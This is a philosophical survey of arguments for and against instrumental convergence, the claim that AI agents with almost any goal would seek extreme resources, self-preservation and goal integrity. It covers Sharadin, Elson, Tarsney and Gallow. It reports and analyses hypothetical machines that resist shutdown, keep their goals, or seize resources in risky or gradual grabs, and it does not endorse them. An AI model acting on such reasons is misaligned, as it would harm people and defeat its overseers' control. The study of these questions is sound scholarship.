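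Some philosophers accept a much stronger "only if" claim. On the view that DiPaolo and Behrends call Humean promotionalism, an agent has a reason *of any kind* to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's desires. A machine would then have no reason to spare human beings unless sparing them promoted something it wanted. Bostrom's argument doesn't need this claim, but the claim would remove some of the reasons that might otherwise count against what the machine has reason to do.

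### Why resources seem to promote almost anything

To show how reasons could converge, Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whichever agent presses it. Setting aside some technical complications, every agent has a reason to press this button, whatever its goals are. The second premise is plausible to the extent that resources are like the button.

Energy comes close, because an agent can use it directly, or sell what it doesn't need and buy something it does. As long as the agent can trade or store any surplus, there seems to be no point at which more would be useless. Sharadin grants that this is intuitive, although he later rejects the premise. He also grants that a reason for extreme acquisition would be dangerous, because an agent that acted on it might deprive people of resources they need.

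Bostrom answers two doubts about whether the premise covers enough goals. One is that some agents might care only about a small region, such as their home planet. He replies that such an agent could still use resources from elsewhere to build computers for working out how to use the region better, and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would bring less benefit than the last, but he expects that acquiring more would also keep getting easier, so the agent might go on acquiring resources indefinitely.

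The other doubt is about agents that care less about results the further off they are. Suppose an agent's value for future resources falls exponentially with time. The speed of light limits how fast the agent can expand, so its resources can grow only polynomially, which is too slow to make up for the discount in the long run. Further expansion might eventually seem not worth planning for. Bostrom replies that the agent would discount the costs as well. The benefits of sending one more probe in 100 million years would matter very little to the agent now, but so would the cost, so a probe that would be worth sending without the discount is still worth sending with it.

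These replies support the premise only for an agent with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. For such an agent, they make it hard to exclude a goal just because it is local or the agent is impatient.

### Earlier arguments of the same kind

Philosophers argued from shared instrumental reasons long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Sharadin describes five cases. On a common interpretation, Kant held that human beings are limited and sometimes need one another's help, whatever their goals, so they have a reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help. John Rawls argued that "primary goods" are worth wanting whatever one's idea of a good life. He used this to explain which principles of justice people would agree on if they didn't know their own place in society.

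Christine Korsgaard argued that all rational agents have a reason to value their own capacity to have goals, and tried to derive a commitment to morality from this. Mark Schroeder holds that reasons for action depend on desires, which seems to leave no room for moral reasons that everyone shares. He answers that some actions might promote people's desires whatever those desires are. Instrumentalists about evidence think we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps us achieve our goals. They say this holds for almost any goal, so people with different goals still have a reason to follow the evidence.

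As Sharadin notes, all five arguments are controversial and lead to conclusions most people would welcome. Bostrom uses the same pattern to reach an alarming conclusion. But an argument of this pattern that works for one kind of agent may not work for another. Kant's argument, on this interpretation, depends on human limits. A machine powerful enough never to need help would not have the reason Kant described, but it might still have a use for more energy.

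Elson remarks, crediting Daan Evers, that Schroeder's attempt to find reasons that everyone shares depends on the idea that it takes very little for there to be a reason. The less an action has to do to promote a desire, the easier it is to find an action that promotes everyone's desires, and the same applies to Bostrom's second premise.

### Four goals and three options

Elson's own account makes it very easy for an agent to have a reason to do something. On the worst-option baseline, extreme acquisition promotes a goal as long as the agent could do something else that would make the goal less likely. This condition fails only if extreme acquisition is as bad for the goal as anything the agent could do, or if the agent can't affect the goal at all, as with a goal about the past or about whether some distant atom decays in the next 30 seconds. An agent with many options can almost always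 do something worse for its goal than gathering resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, for instance, could erase its own software. So on this baseline, the second premise is true of nearly any goal that the agent can affect, and the conclusion follows almost automatically.

The following table illustrates this with invented numbers for four goals that Sharadin discusses. Each agent has only one goal and must choose between acquiring no resources, a moderate amount or an extreme amount. The first three columns of figures give the agent's chance of achieving its goal under each option, allowing for the risk that its attempt to acquire resources will fail. The last two give the increase over its worst option.

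| Goal | None | Moderate | Extreme | Increase from moderate | Increase from extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a stick of gum | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Counting a beach's sand | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Staying middle-class | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Calculating a long run of pi | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Extreme acquisition is a means to three of the four goals, but not to staying middle-class, which a vast fortune would make impossible. Moderate acquisition is a means to all four. So the low baseline makes it easy to find a reason for the dangerous option, but at least as easy to find one for the safe option.

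Some of the reasons for extreme acquisition also have substantial weight. On Bedke's formula, the agent that wants gum has equally weighty reasons to seek a vast fortune and to seek a moderate sum. Each has 89% of the weight of its reason to buy the gum.

Even this exception can disappear if the agent has a worse option. Suppose that someone who becomes extremely rich has a 0.001 chance of losing the fortune and ending up middle-class, and that the agent could instead take a binding vow of poverty, which would leave it no chance of staying middle-class. Extreme acquisition is then no longer the worst option, so the agent has a reason to seek a vast fortune *in order to stay middle-class*. The reason is tiny, but the three-step argument requires only that it exist. This is better seen as evidence that, on this baseline, an agent can have a reason to do something that would almost certainly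 defeat its purpose, although a promotionalist could take it as further support for the second premise.

To predict what an agent will do, we need to know which option it has most reason to take. If it has a single goal, that is the option most likely to achieve the goal. In the table, extreme acquisition is best for counting sand and calculating pi, moderate acquisition is best for staying middle-class, and the two are equally good for buying gum.

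Bostrom relies on a comparison of this kind when he imagines a machine that calculates pi and cooperates with people because cooperation serves its goal. If the machine came to expect more digits from destroying the human species than from continuing to cooperate, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". On a permissive principle, the machine might have had a reason for both courses of action all along, so merely having a reason could not explain the change.

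Reasons for the safe option also depend on what else is available. If the machine could choose only between moderate and extreme acquisition, moderate acquisition would be its worst option for calculating pi, so on the worst-option baseline the machine would have no reason to choose it. Even with all three options, Elson's view implies that the machine has both a reason for moderate acquisition and a reason against it, because extreme acquisition would be better for its goal. The agent that wants gum has no such reason against acquiring a moderate sum, since no other option is better for its goal.

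In a footnote, Sharadin suggests that Elson's view also appears to undermine Bostrom's conclusion, because extreme acquisition will not typically outrank everything else the agent could do. But Elson requires an action to outrank all others only for it to be what the agent has *most* reason to do, not for the agent to have some reason to do it. So Elson's view supports the conclusion as Sharadin states it, though it gives much less support to the prediction that agents will act on that reason.

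Sharadin's remark would fit Justin Snedegar's stricter rule better, since that rule allows a reason only for the single best option. In the table, this leaves a reason for extreme acquisition in the sand and pi cases, and for moderate acquisition in the middle-class case. But the agent that wants gum has no reason for either of its two best options, because they tie. This is hard to believe, since the agent could easily buy the gum with either one.

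### What the transmission principles yield

The principles that determine which means inherit a reason start from a reason for the end, whereas promotionalism starts from a goal. To compare them, suppose that each agent in the table has a final reason to achieve its goal.

Liberal Transmission gives much the same results as the worst-option baseline. An agent that wants to buy gum, count sand or calculate pi has a reason to acquire a fortune if a fortune would help, and a reason to acquire a moderate sum if that would help. Once the agent has bought its gum, it no longer has a reason to take means to buying it, like the traveller who has already reached Oxford. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi without end never finishes, so its reason to take means to that end doesn't lapse in this way.

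Raz's facilitative principle is also permissive, but it applies only to plans with a reasonable chance of success, so it could favour the dangerous option. Suppose that the plan of extreme acquisition has a 0.50 chance of calculating the long run of pi, the moderate plan has a 0.20 chance, and only the first chance is reasonable. The machine would then have a reason to follow the extreme plan and no reason to follow the safer, moderate one.

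Best Means Transmission and Optimal Means Transmission are harder to apply, because they concern means that are *sufficient* for the end, and no option in the table guarantees success. We could relax this requirement and ask which option is the best means given its chances. For buying gum, the best means is clearly moderate acquisition, which works just as well as extreme acquisition and takes far less effort. For calculating pi, extreme acquisition is more effective, but Kiesewetter and Gertken also count how well a means fits with the agent's other final reasons. Moderate acquisition might therefore be the better means overall if the machine has a final reason not to harm people, but if its only final reason is to calculate digits, harm to people does not make extreme acquisition a worse means. Whether these principles support Bostrom's conclusion thus depends partly on whether agents have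 final reasons that don't come from their goals.

Generic Instrumental Reason alone implies that the machine has a reason to take some means to calculating pi, but it does not imply that the machine has a reason for extreme acquisition in particular.

Necessary Means Transmission is the most widely accepted of these principles, but it gives the least support to Bostrom's claim about resources. None of the four agents needs extreme resources, since each has some chance of success with a moderate amount. The machine calculating pi does need some resources, because it has no chance without them. The other three have a small chance even with none, so they do not need to acquire any. Extreme resources would be necessary only for an unusually demanding goal, such as storing more digits than any moderate collection of computers could hold.

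The principle better supports another of Bostrom's subgoals, self-preservation. If a machine's goal is that *it* calculate a billion digits, it can't achieve this without operating until it finishes. Its reason to calculate the digits therefore gives it a reason to keep operating, whatever the right baseline for promotion is. Broome's case of the patient who takes the day off but never sees her doctor raises little difficulty here, as long as the machine will go on to do the calculating. If Kiesewetter is right that the reason for a necessary means is as strong as the reason for the end, the reason to keep operating is as strong as the reason to calculate the digits.

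If the goal is only that *someone* calculate the digits, the machine may not need to survive, because another system could do the work. Bostrom notes that software agents could switch bodies or make exact copies of themselves, so such an agent might have little instrumental reason to preserve any particular copy or piece of hardware. He suggests that keeping the same goals could matter more to it than survival in the ordinary sense.

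Even when an agent must achieve its goal itself, how long it needs to survive depends on the goal. The agent that wants gum needs to operate only until it has bought the gum, while one that wants to calculate pi forever has a reason never to let anyone switch it off.

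## The argument that a sound account of promotion blocks convergence

In a paper published in *Philosophical Studies* in October 2024, Sharadin accepts the first premise of the three-step argument, which links promotion to reasons, but rejects the second, that seeking extreme resources promotes almost any goal. If the conclusion were true, it might be a reason not to build such machines, and he thinks we should not accept a claim with those stakes on intuition alone. He argues that neither of the two main kinds of account of promotion, probabilistic and fit-based, supports the second premise.

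His argument about probability relies on the view he defended in Sharadin and Dellsén, that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. If that view is right, both the premise and the conclusion are incomplete until we say what the machine would do instead of seeking extreme resources.

### A reason to eat people rather than poison

Sharadin illustrates this with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison, because the poison would kill him. If we concluded from this that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever he wants, we would also seem to have a good reason to avoid him.

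But it follows only that Brett has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*. This would lead him to eat people only if he had to choose between the two. If he could also eat a sandwich, we can't predict what he will eat from the comparison with poison.

Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument likewise seems alarming because it leaves out a comparison. Once we put the comparison back, the argument is worrying only if some alternative meets two conditions. Seeking extreme resources rather than taking that alternative must promote almost any goal, and it must be dangerous for a machine to have a reason to make that choice. Sharadin considers two alternatives, seeking no resources and seeking a moderate amount, and argues that each meets only one of the conditions.

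Brett's case shows that leaving out a comparison can mislead people. But for almost any goal, Brett has much better options than eating people, whereas Bostrom and his critics disagree about whether a machine has better options than seeking extreme resources.

### Extreme resources rather than none

Sharadin finds it very plausible that seeking extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal. But he denies that the resulting reason is dangerous, because it would lead a machine to act dangerously only if the machine had just those two options. That is one very specific situation, whereas Bostrom claimed that machines would have dangerous reasons in a wide range of situations.

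It may also be easy to avoid. Sharadin suggests that we could guarantee every agent, artificial or human, a basic income large enough to provide moderate resources. He argues that if superintelligent machines were as dangerous as Bostrom thinks, whatever they wanted, we should not be able to make them safe just by paying them an income. He is not proposing the income as a safety policy.

A guaranteed income would not make every machine safe, though. It would give each machine a third option, but whether the machine settled for it would depend on its goal. A machine whose goal was to get a stick of gum could buy one and stop. If the goal was to calculate digits of pi, the machine might spend its income on computers and then look for ways to get more. The income therefore helps only if moderate resources would serve the machine's goal as well as extreme ones, and the argument depends on that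 comparison.

The all-or-nothing comparison is also harder to dismiss for some of Bostrom's other subgoals, including self-preservation. Sharadin says his argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour, such as seeking extreme power or influence. But when someone is about to switch a machine off, it will either keep running or stop, and there is no obvious equivalent of a moderate amount of resources. Machines could face this situation often, since people switch them off for many reasons.

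Tarsney's formal model supports a reason to survive in this situation. An agent that survives could choose to do nothing, which would presumably have much the same results as being destroyed. Survival therefore leaves open everything that destruction does, and usually much more. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen final goals is more likely than not to choose one option over another if it leaves open every prospect the other does and some further ones. He notes that applying this result to survival takes some idealisation.

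Even so, an AI could have a reason to keep running rather than stop without having a reason to fight its operators rather than try to persuade them or hand the work to another system. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument from convergence to resisting shutdown needs substantial further assumptions, and it lists Sharadin among the critics of that argument.

### Extreme resources rather than a moderate amount

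Sharadin agrees that if people are safe only when machines seek no more than moderate resources, a reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous in a wide range of situations. But he denies that almost every goal provides such a reason. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. Someone who wants to be middle-class would defeat that goal by getting extremely rich. Sharadin thinks it is trivial to come up with more examples.

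Bostrom allows exceptions, so the examples matter only if they represent a large share of the goals that machines might have. Sharadin's classification of particular goals is also open to doubt. He writes that seeking extreme rather than moderate resources promotes a goal only if the goal *requires* extreme resources. But his own contrastive account sets a weaker condition, on which doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. A machine may be able to count the grains of sand on a beach with moderate resources but be more likely to finish with extreme ones. Seeking extreme resources could then promote its goal even though the goal doesn't require them.

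The word "moderate" also has two meanings here. In the gum example, it means enough for the goal, while in the claim about danger it means safe for people. An amount that is enough for gum is also safe, but this might not be true of other goals. Counting the sand on every beach in the world might take far fewer resources than the planet contains, yet still take more than people could safely give up.

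Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a reply that covers even the gum example. He argues that an agent can always use more resources because it is never quite certain that it has succeeded, as with the agent that keeps recounting its paperclips. A machine that had bought some gum could spend a fortune testing whether it was really gum, and then checking the test equipment.

On the contrastive view, this reply is stronger than it may seem, because any increase in probability, however small, is enough for promotion. If moderate resources give the machine a 0.99 chance of buying gum and extreme resources give it a 0.999 chance, the two are not equally good for its goal. The example works only if the chances are exactly equal or if seeking more resources makes success less likely.

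Sharadin's wording partly protects his argument, because he wants the gum *right now* and making a million dollars first would take too long. But many goals have no such deadline. A machine whose goal is only to have bought some gum at some point has plenty of time for more checks.

### Whether the argument needs the contrastive view

Sharadin thinks anyone who explains promotion in terms of probability should accept the contrastive view, because it avoids the problems with the usual baselines. This matters to his argument because some of the other accounts make Bostrom's premise much easier to defend. Suppose a machine would have the same chance of buying gum with moderate resources as with extreme resources, and a much smaller chance if it did nothing or sought no resources.

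| Account of promotion | Does seeking extreme resources promote buying gum? |
|---|---|
| Better than doing nothing (Schroeder) | Yes |
| Better than not doing it (Finlay) | Only if the machine might otherwise have sought no resources |
| Better than the worst option (Elson) | Yes |
| Contrastive (Sharadin and Dellsén) | Yes, rather than seeking none, but not rather than seeking a moderate amount |

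Elson ends his paper with four accounts of promotion that he thinks are still worth considering: Schroeder's view, the contrastive view, his own view, and a ranking of actions with no baseline. He ultimately rejects Schroeder's view as an account of reasons, but two of the four imply that seeking extreme resources promotes buying gum.

So Sharadin has not shown that every serious account of promotion blocks the argument. But his point about Brett does not depend on the contrastive view. On Elson's account, Brett has a reason to eat people, not just a reason to eat people rather than poison, because he could do worse by eating poison. That should not make anyone more afraid of him. Likewise, if a machine has a reason to seek extreme resources only because it could do worse by seeking none, we learn very little from this about what it will do.

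Someone who rejects the contrastive view can therefore accept Bostrom's conclusion and still deny that it is alarming. Predicting what the machine will do depends on how seeking extreme resources compares with its best alternatives, and the contrastive view and Elson's view give the same results for those comparisons.

### Resources and resemblance

The other half of Sharadin's case concerns the fit-based account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. He imagines all the worlds in which Sia wants to count the sand on a beach, ordered by how many resources she has. There is no reason to expect the worlds where she has the most resources to match her goal best, because her goal is only about counting the sand.

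Likewise, if someone already has a million dollars, gaining one more does not make the world any more like one where he has bought a stick of gum. Sharadin concludes that, on this account, extreme resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves them. A machine with such a goal could be dangerous, but the danger would come from that particular goal, whereas Bostrom was trying to show that machines would be dangerous whatever their goals.

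One might object that any two worlds differ at least slightly in how much they resemble a third, so an extra dollar must make some difference to the fit. Sharadin replies that some questions about resemblance have no good answer. He compares a world where you are US Treasury Secretary and married to the president with one where you hold the same office but are engaged to the president. He thinks that asking which of these is more like the actual world is a bad question.

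A more serious problem is that his argument ignores what Sia would do with the resources. If a possible world includes everything that ever happens in it, a world where she buys a thousand counting machines may also be one where they count the whole beach, which fits her goal very well. On this reading, resources can promote a goal that doesn't mention them.

We could avoid this result by comparing only how things stand immediately after each action. But then hardly any preparation would promote anything. Someone who has walked to the store but not yet bought any gum hasn't made the world more like one where he has bought some, so he would have had no instrumental reason to walk there. If the fit-based account can't explain why people walk to the store, its failure to explain why machines would seek resources is a weak objection to Bostrom.

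Sharadin allows that resources could make Sia more likely to finish counting, for example by giving her more time. But he replies that anyone who counts this as promotion has returned to a probabilistic account and must again say what the probability is being compared with. He also regards the version based on expected fit as strictly better than the simple one. So the simple version is not a serious rival to the contrastive argument, and the fit-based half of his case adds little to the first half.

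Expected fit also matters for one of Bostrom's own examples, the goal of calculating all the digits of pi. Nobody could finish, so the probability of achieving this goal is zero whatever a machine does. On a purely probabilistic account, contrastive or not, no action promotes it. This would block Bostrom's argument, but it would also imply that the machine has no reason to calculate even one digit.

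Bostrom avoids the problem by describing a machine whose goal concerns how many digits it can expect to calculate. Expected fit avoids it too, if a longer run of digits counts as a closer match to the goal. The machine then has a reason to seek extreme rather than moderate resources whenever doing so gives it a higher expected score. So on the account Sharadin and Dellsén proposed, a machine with this goal may well have the dangerous reason to seek extreme resources.

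### Having resources and seeking them

Sharadin calls goals like this "open-ended" and acknowledges that they may seem to escape his argument. If seeking extreme resources is the best way to calculate digits of pi, then a machine with that goal has a reason to seek them whether the alternative is seeking none, seeking a moderate amount, or doing anything else. Specifying the alternative therefore does not make the reason less dangerous.

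Sharadin has two answers. First, Bostrom's conclusion is about almost all goals, so even if Sharadin grants this point, Bostrom would still have to show that most of the goals machines might have are open-ended. Second, the point may not hold even for open-ended goals, because having resources is different from seeking them. For example, Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them.

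People who feel this way are often thinking of what they would have to give up, such as free time. A machine with only one goal has nothing else to give up, so this part of the comparison does not apply to it. But Sharadin also argues that, for any agent, seeking extreme resources is usually harder than seeking moderate ones and can fail more devastatingly. For example, a machine that tried to take over every power station might lose the computers it already had.

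We can work out how much risk would be worth taking. Suppose a machine can be sure of getting moderate resources, which would give it a chance M of achieving its goal. Extreme resources would give it a higher chance, E. But if it tries to get them, there is a probability p that it will fail and have no chance of achieving its goal at all. Trying is better for the goal if and only if

(1 − p) × E > M

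which means that p must be less than 1 − M/E. The following figures are invented.

| Goal | Chance with moderate resources (M) | Chance with extreme resources (E) | Trying is better if the risk of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a long run of pi | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Counting a beach's sand | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Buying a stick of gum | 0.99 | 0.999 | about 0.009 |

The distinction between having and seeking therefore works very well for easy goals, even though, as Bostrom points out, an agent is never quite certain of success. Having a fortune might raise the machine's chance of buying gum from 0.99 to 0.999, but if seeking the fortune carried a 1% risk of ruin, seeking it would be a mistake.

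A machine that has probably already bought the gum no longer has much to lose by trying to get rich, because failing would not undo the purchase. But if the purchase did go wrong, the machine could probably find out by looking in the bag and fix the problem with another dollar. Seeking a fortune would have to work better than these simple steps.

The distinction is a much weaker objection to convergence when extreme resources would greatly advance the goal. In the table, the machine calculating pi should try to get these resources even if the attempt has a 40% chance of ruining everything. Sharadin's argument works for such goals only if the risk is large, and he doesn't estimate the risk.

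Tarsney reaches a similar result in general terms. He considers cases in which one position gives an agent more control over what happens than another, whatever it wants to happen. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. With moderate resources, an agent can give any one of them a 0.8 chance and each of the others a 0.1 chance. With extreme resources, it can give any one a 0.9 chance and each of the others a 0.05 chance. Unless the agent doesn't care which outcome comes about, it will do better with extreme resources.

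He proves that an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly chosen goals is then virtually certain to choose the more powerful position. It would also accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to get there. How small the risk must be depends on the agent's goals, as it does in the table.

Tarsney is cautious about applying this to real resources. It takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that money, energy or computing power would help with *any* end, and real options nearly always involve trade-offs, so they will seldom differ so simply. The goal of staying middle-class is one reason for caution. But his definition of convergence is already comparative, because he defines it by which of two options an agent with random goals would be more likely to choose. Convergence and comparison are therefore compatible, and the important question is which comparisons hold for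 most goals.

The risk depends on how powerful the machine is. A machine that people can easily monitor and switch off could lose everything by grabbing resources. The risk might be tiny for the superintelligent machines in Bostrom's argument, which have very advanced technology and no serious rivals. So the distinction between having and seeking is more reassuring about weaker machines than about superintelligent ones.

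A machine could also acquire resources in stages, rather than choosing once between a moderate and an extreme amount. It could get a moderate amount safely, then use some of it to make the next step safer, and so on. Even if it never had a good reason to try to seize everything at once, it might have a reason at each stage to get a little more. It could end up with extreme resources this way, although people would also have more time to notice and intervene.

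For a goal with no end, how much the machine gains at each stage depends on how we measure success. Scores for fit can't go above 1, so if every extra digit of pi improves the score, later digits must eventually improve it by almost nothing. Suppose a machine is sure to score 0.90 with moderate resources. With extreme resources it would score 0.99, but if it tried to get them and failed, it would score 0. It should try only if the risk of failure is below about 9%. A machine that valued every extra digit equally would accept far greater risks.

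No one seems to have published a detailed reply to Sharadin's argument. Tarsney mentions the argument only in a footnote, as a sceptical view of convergence arguments.

### How weak the reasons might be

Sharadin also thinks that if almost all machines do have reasons for dangerous behaviour, those reasons are probably very weak, though his main argument does not rely on this. He defends this claim in a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?*, which he describes as arguing that the reasons are potentially as weak as a reason can be. He adds that machines will plausibly also have strong reasons to seek moderate resources, which leaves open what they would have most reason to do.

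One point in favour of his claim is that a reason shared by almost all agents may be only as strong as it is for the agents with the least to gain. If we measure strength by the rise in probability, as Bedke does, the machine that wants gum has very little reason to have extreme rather than moderate resources. In the table, they raise its chance of success by only 0.009, so the reason has less than a hundredth of the goal's weight. For the machine calculating pi, the rise is 0.40. Many machines might have a strong reason, but we could not say that a given machine does without knowing something about its goal.

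A weak reason can still decide what an agent does if nothing opposes it. If a machine gained only slightly from taking resources that people needed, and had no reason not to, it would have most reason to take them. So the weakness of these reasons is reassuring only if machines also have opposing reasons, such as a reason not to harm people.

Thorstad distinguishes two ways a machine's values might make it willing to disempower humanity. In "catastrophic underweighting", it cares far too little about some ways of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it values its other goals so highly that, by its own values, achieving them to a feasible degree would outweigh the harm. If Sharadin is right that the reasons are very weak, swamping is unlikely, because a very weak reason could hardly outweigh a serious concern for people. But underweighting could still be dangerous, since even a very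 weak reason would be enough for a machine that did not care about people at all.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have slightly wrong values, such as placing a little too much value on people drinking green tea. But he argues that it would take much more evidence to show that their values will be wrong enough to cause either kind of catastrophe.

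## Whether reasons can converge when any goal is possible

Bostrom presents his argument as neutral about what a machine wants. Sharadin thinks it stops being neutral once we ask what the machine would do instead of seeking extreme resources, as his contrastive account requires. The argument then works only for goals that extreme resources serve better than moderate ones. A defender could reply that most of the goals a superintelligent machine might have are like this. The orthogonality thesis can't support that reply, because it is about which goals are possible, not which are likely. Sharadin adds that Bostrom isn't entitled to rely on a claim about likely goals if his argument is meant to be agnostic about goals.

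The fact that a machine could have any goal doesn't rule out conclusions about what it has reason to do. A coin tossed a thousand times could land in any sequence of heads and tails, but we can still be almost sure of getting between 400 and 600 heads. Similarly, any goal could be possible even if nearly all goals gave an agent a reason to gather resources. So the orthogonality thesis is consistent with the convergence thesis, which covers a wide range of goals and allows exceptions.

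In the coin example, we can predict the number of heads because we know how likely each sequence is. The orthogonality thesis doesn't specify how likely each goal is. Bostrom therefore has to assume something about how goals are distributed, even if he remains neutral about the goal of any particular machine.

### What "most goals" could mean

To say that *most* goals favour one action over another, we need a way of assigning probabilities to goals. We can't just count them, because infinitely many can favour each action. A machine might want to buy one stick of gum, or two, or three, and so on, or it might want to calculate a million digits of pi, or two million, and so on. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow proves more generally that if two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one.

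*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk slide from the possibility of a mind with alien motives to a stronger claim, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. Gallow takes a similar step when he writes that if orthogonality is true and nobody designs a superintelligence's desires, we should think of them as drawn at random from all possible desires. This doesn't follow from orthogonality alone, because desires can all be possible without being equally likely, just as a biased coin can produce any sequence of tosses.

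Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument. He thinks it is fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want any of countless other things. He also warns that people can make assumptions about desires without noticing. Some people have told him that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost and so would be more willing to acquire them. But a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so saying that its costs would be low already says something about its desires.

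### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and considers all the ways the world could turn out, as far as she can tell. Her desires give each of these possible worlds a score, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. We don't know the scores, so he treats them as random, subject to three conditions:

- We expect the same score, on average, for every world.
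- A score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the scores of some worlds tells us nothing about the scores of the others.

He then specifies a decision and asks what Sia would choose if she maximised expected utility. If she has n options and more than a 1/n chance of choosing a particular one, that option is convergent in a weak sense.

The possible worlds include what Sia does as well as what results from it, and Gallow calls a decision of this kind a "grand world" decision. A machine that calculates pi might not want to stop calculating to gather resources, and he thinks we shouldn't rule this out in advance.

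If Sia has only two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more, some options can be likelier choices than others. Suppose one action is certain to lead to a particular world, while another is equally likely to lead to any of four. The expected utility of the second action is an average of four scores, and averages tend to fall near the middle. The first action is therefore more likely to be Sia's best option, and also more likely to be her worst. If all the scores come from the same bell curve, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

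√(the sum, over all worlds W, of Pr(W given the action)²)

This is 1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, so the first bias Gallow finds is towards actions that leave less to chance.

The second bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of five days, and she must take exactly one. If her desires are random, each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, so there is a 0.8 chance that she will turn down the first prize and wait. This is consistent with the result about pairs of options. Sia is equally likely to prefer either of the first two prizes, but she has five possible plans, one for each prize, and four of them begin with waiting. Gallow finds this bias whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or works out what she would choose on each later day, though its size may differ.

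The third bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, A and B, and can first change her desires so that she would certainly choose A. If she keeps her desires, she will get whichever prize she now prefers. Changing them is better only if "change and get A" scores higher than both "keep and get A" and "keep and get B". If all three scores come from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that she will keep her desires. This supports Bostrom's claim about goal-content integrity, at least in simple cases.

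Gallow doesn't find a bias towards any of Bostrom's other four subgoals: survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He sees no reason to think they generally leave less to chance. If Sia enhanced her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she would choose afterwards.

A bias towards having more choices also differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Gallow concludes that if she commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal, because so many of her plans begin with playing. But the example is unusual because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing further to choose, whereas an agent that survives usually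 has more choices ahead of it than one that doesn't.

A reader of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft that he posted online for comment, objected that more control over the future would be very valuable for most random desires, so most agents would take steps such as improving their technology early on and use the extra power later. Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. There may be more plans that begin with such steps, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

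The reader answered by comparing two plans. In one, Sia makes a million small changes to the world. In the other, she improves her technology first and then makes 999,999 larger changes. The reader said that even if she is equally likely to prefer either plan to the other, we can't infer from this whether her favourite plan overall begins with improving technology. The reader thought that for most desires it probably would.

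The reader also suggested removing both biases by giving Sia the same number of options at each step and leaving nothing to chance. But on Gallow's three conditions, she would then be no more likely to begin with technology than with anything else, since each plan would lead to its own world with its own independent score. Larger changes would help her only if similar worlds tended to have similar scores, because she could then search a more varied set of worlds for a good one. Gallow's third condition rules this pattern out, but the goals in Bostrom's examples have it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible values a million almost as much as a million and one. A random draw on Gallow's conditions would almost never produce such an agent, so we can learn little about such agents from his failure to find a bias towards technology.

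Gallow concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe, because an option can be more likely than others and still be unlikely. If someone asks him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he is very unlikely to pick either.

### Power as a range of prospects

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how goals are distributed. He assumes that an agent is equally likely to assign any given utilities to the possible outcomes in one order as in another. He also assumes that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, but otherwise rules out no pattern of utilities in advance. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent of one another.

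Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent's options are a set of "lotteries", each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome, and the agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of them. He concludes, with qualifications, that power is a convergent goal. His results about survival and resources show that an agent with random goals tends to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does, plus others.

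Tarsney extends this to information. If new information is free, gaining it can't reduce an agent's range of lotteries, because the agent could ignore it and act as it would have done anyway. He assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximising expected utility. Such an agent may not know what it will choose after learning more, but it can expect that choice to serve its present goals at least as well as the one it would have made without the information. The argument therefore need not conflict with Gallow's suggestion that an enhanced mind leaves more to chance.

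These results require the more powerful position to offer everything the less powerful one does, which is impossible in Gallow's grand world decisions. If outcomes include whether the agent sought power, then seeking power rules out every outcome in which it didn't. Tarsney's clearest results are therefore about agents that don't care how they reach an outcome. He acknowledges that we can't be certain an agent would seek power, because it might be strongly averse to doing so. But he suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, it is just as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it. It might then still be more likely to choose the more powerful position.

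Tarsney also tries to compare positions that offer different outcomes, by asking whether one range of lotteries would contain the other if we swapped some of the outcomes. This gives weaker results, because an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the position that is more powerful in this sense, but sometimes no more likely. For example, a lower path might give an agent a choice between two lotteries, while an upper path gives it only one. If both lotteries on the lower path make outcome 2 more likely than outcome 1, and the upper path does the reverse, the agent will take the upper path if it prefers outcome 1 and the lower path if it prefers outcome 2. The extra option therefore doesn't make the agent more likely to take the lower path.

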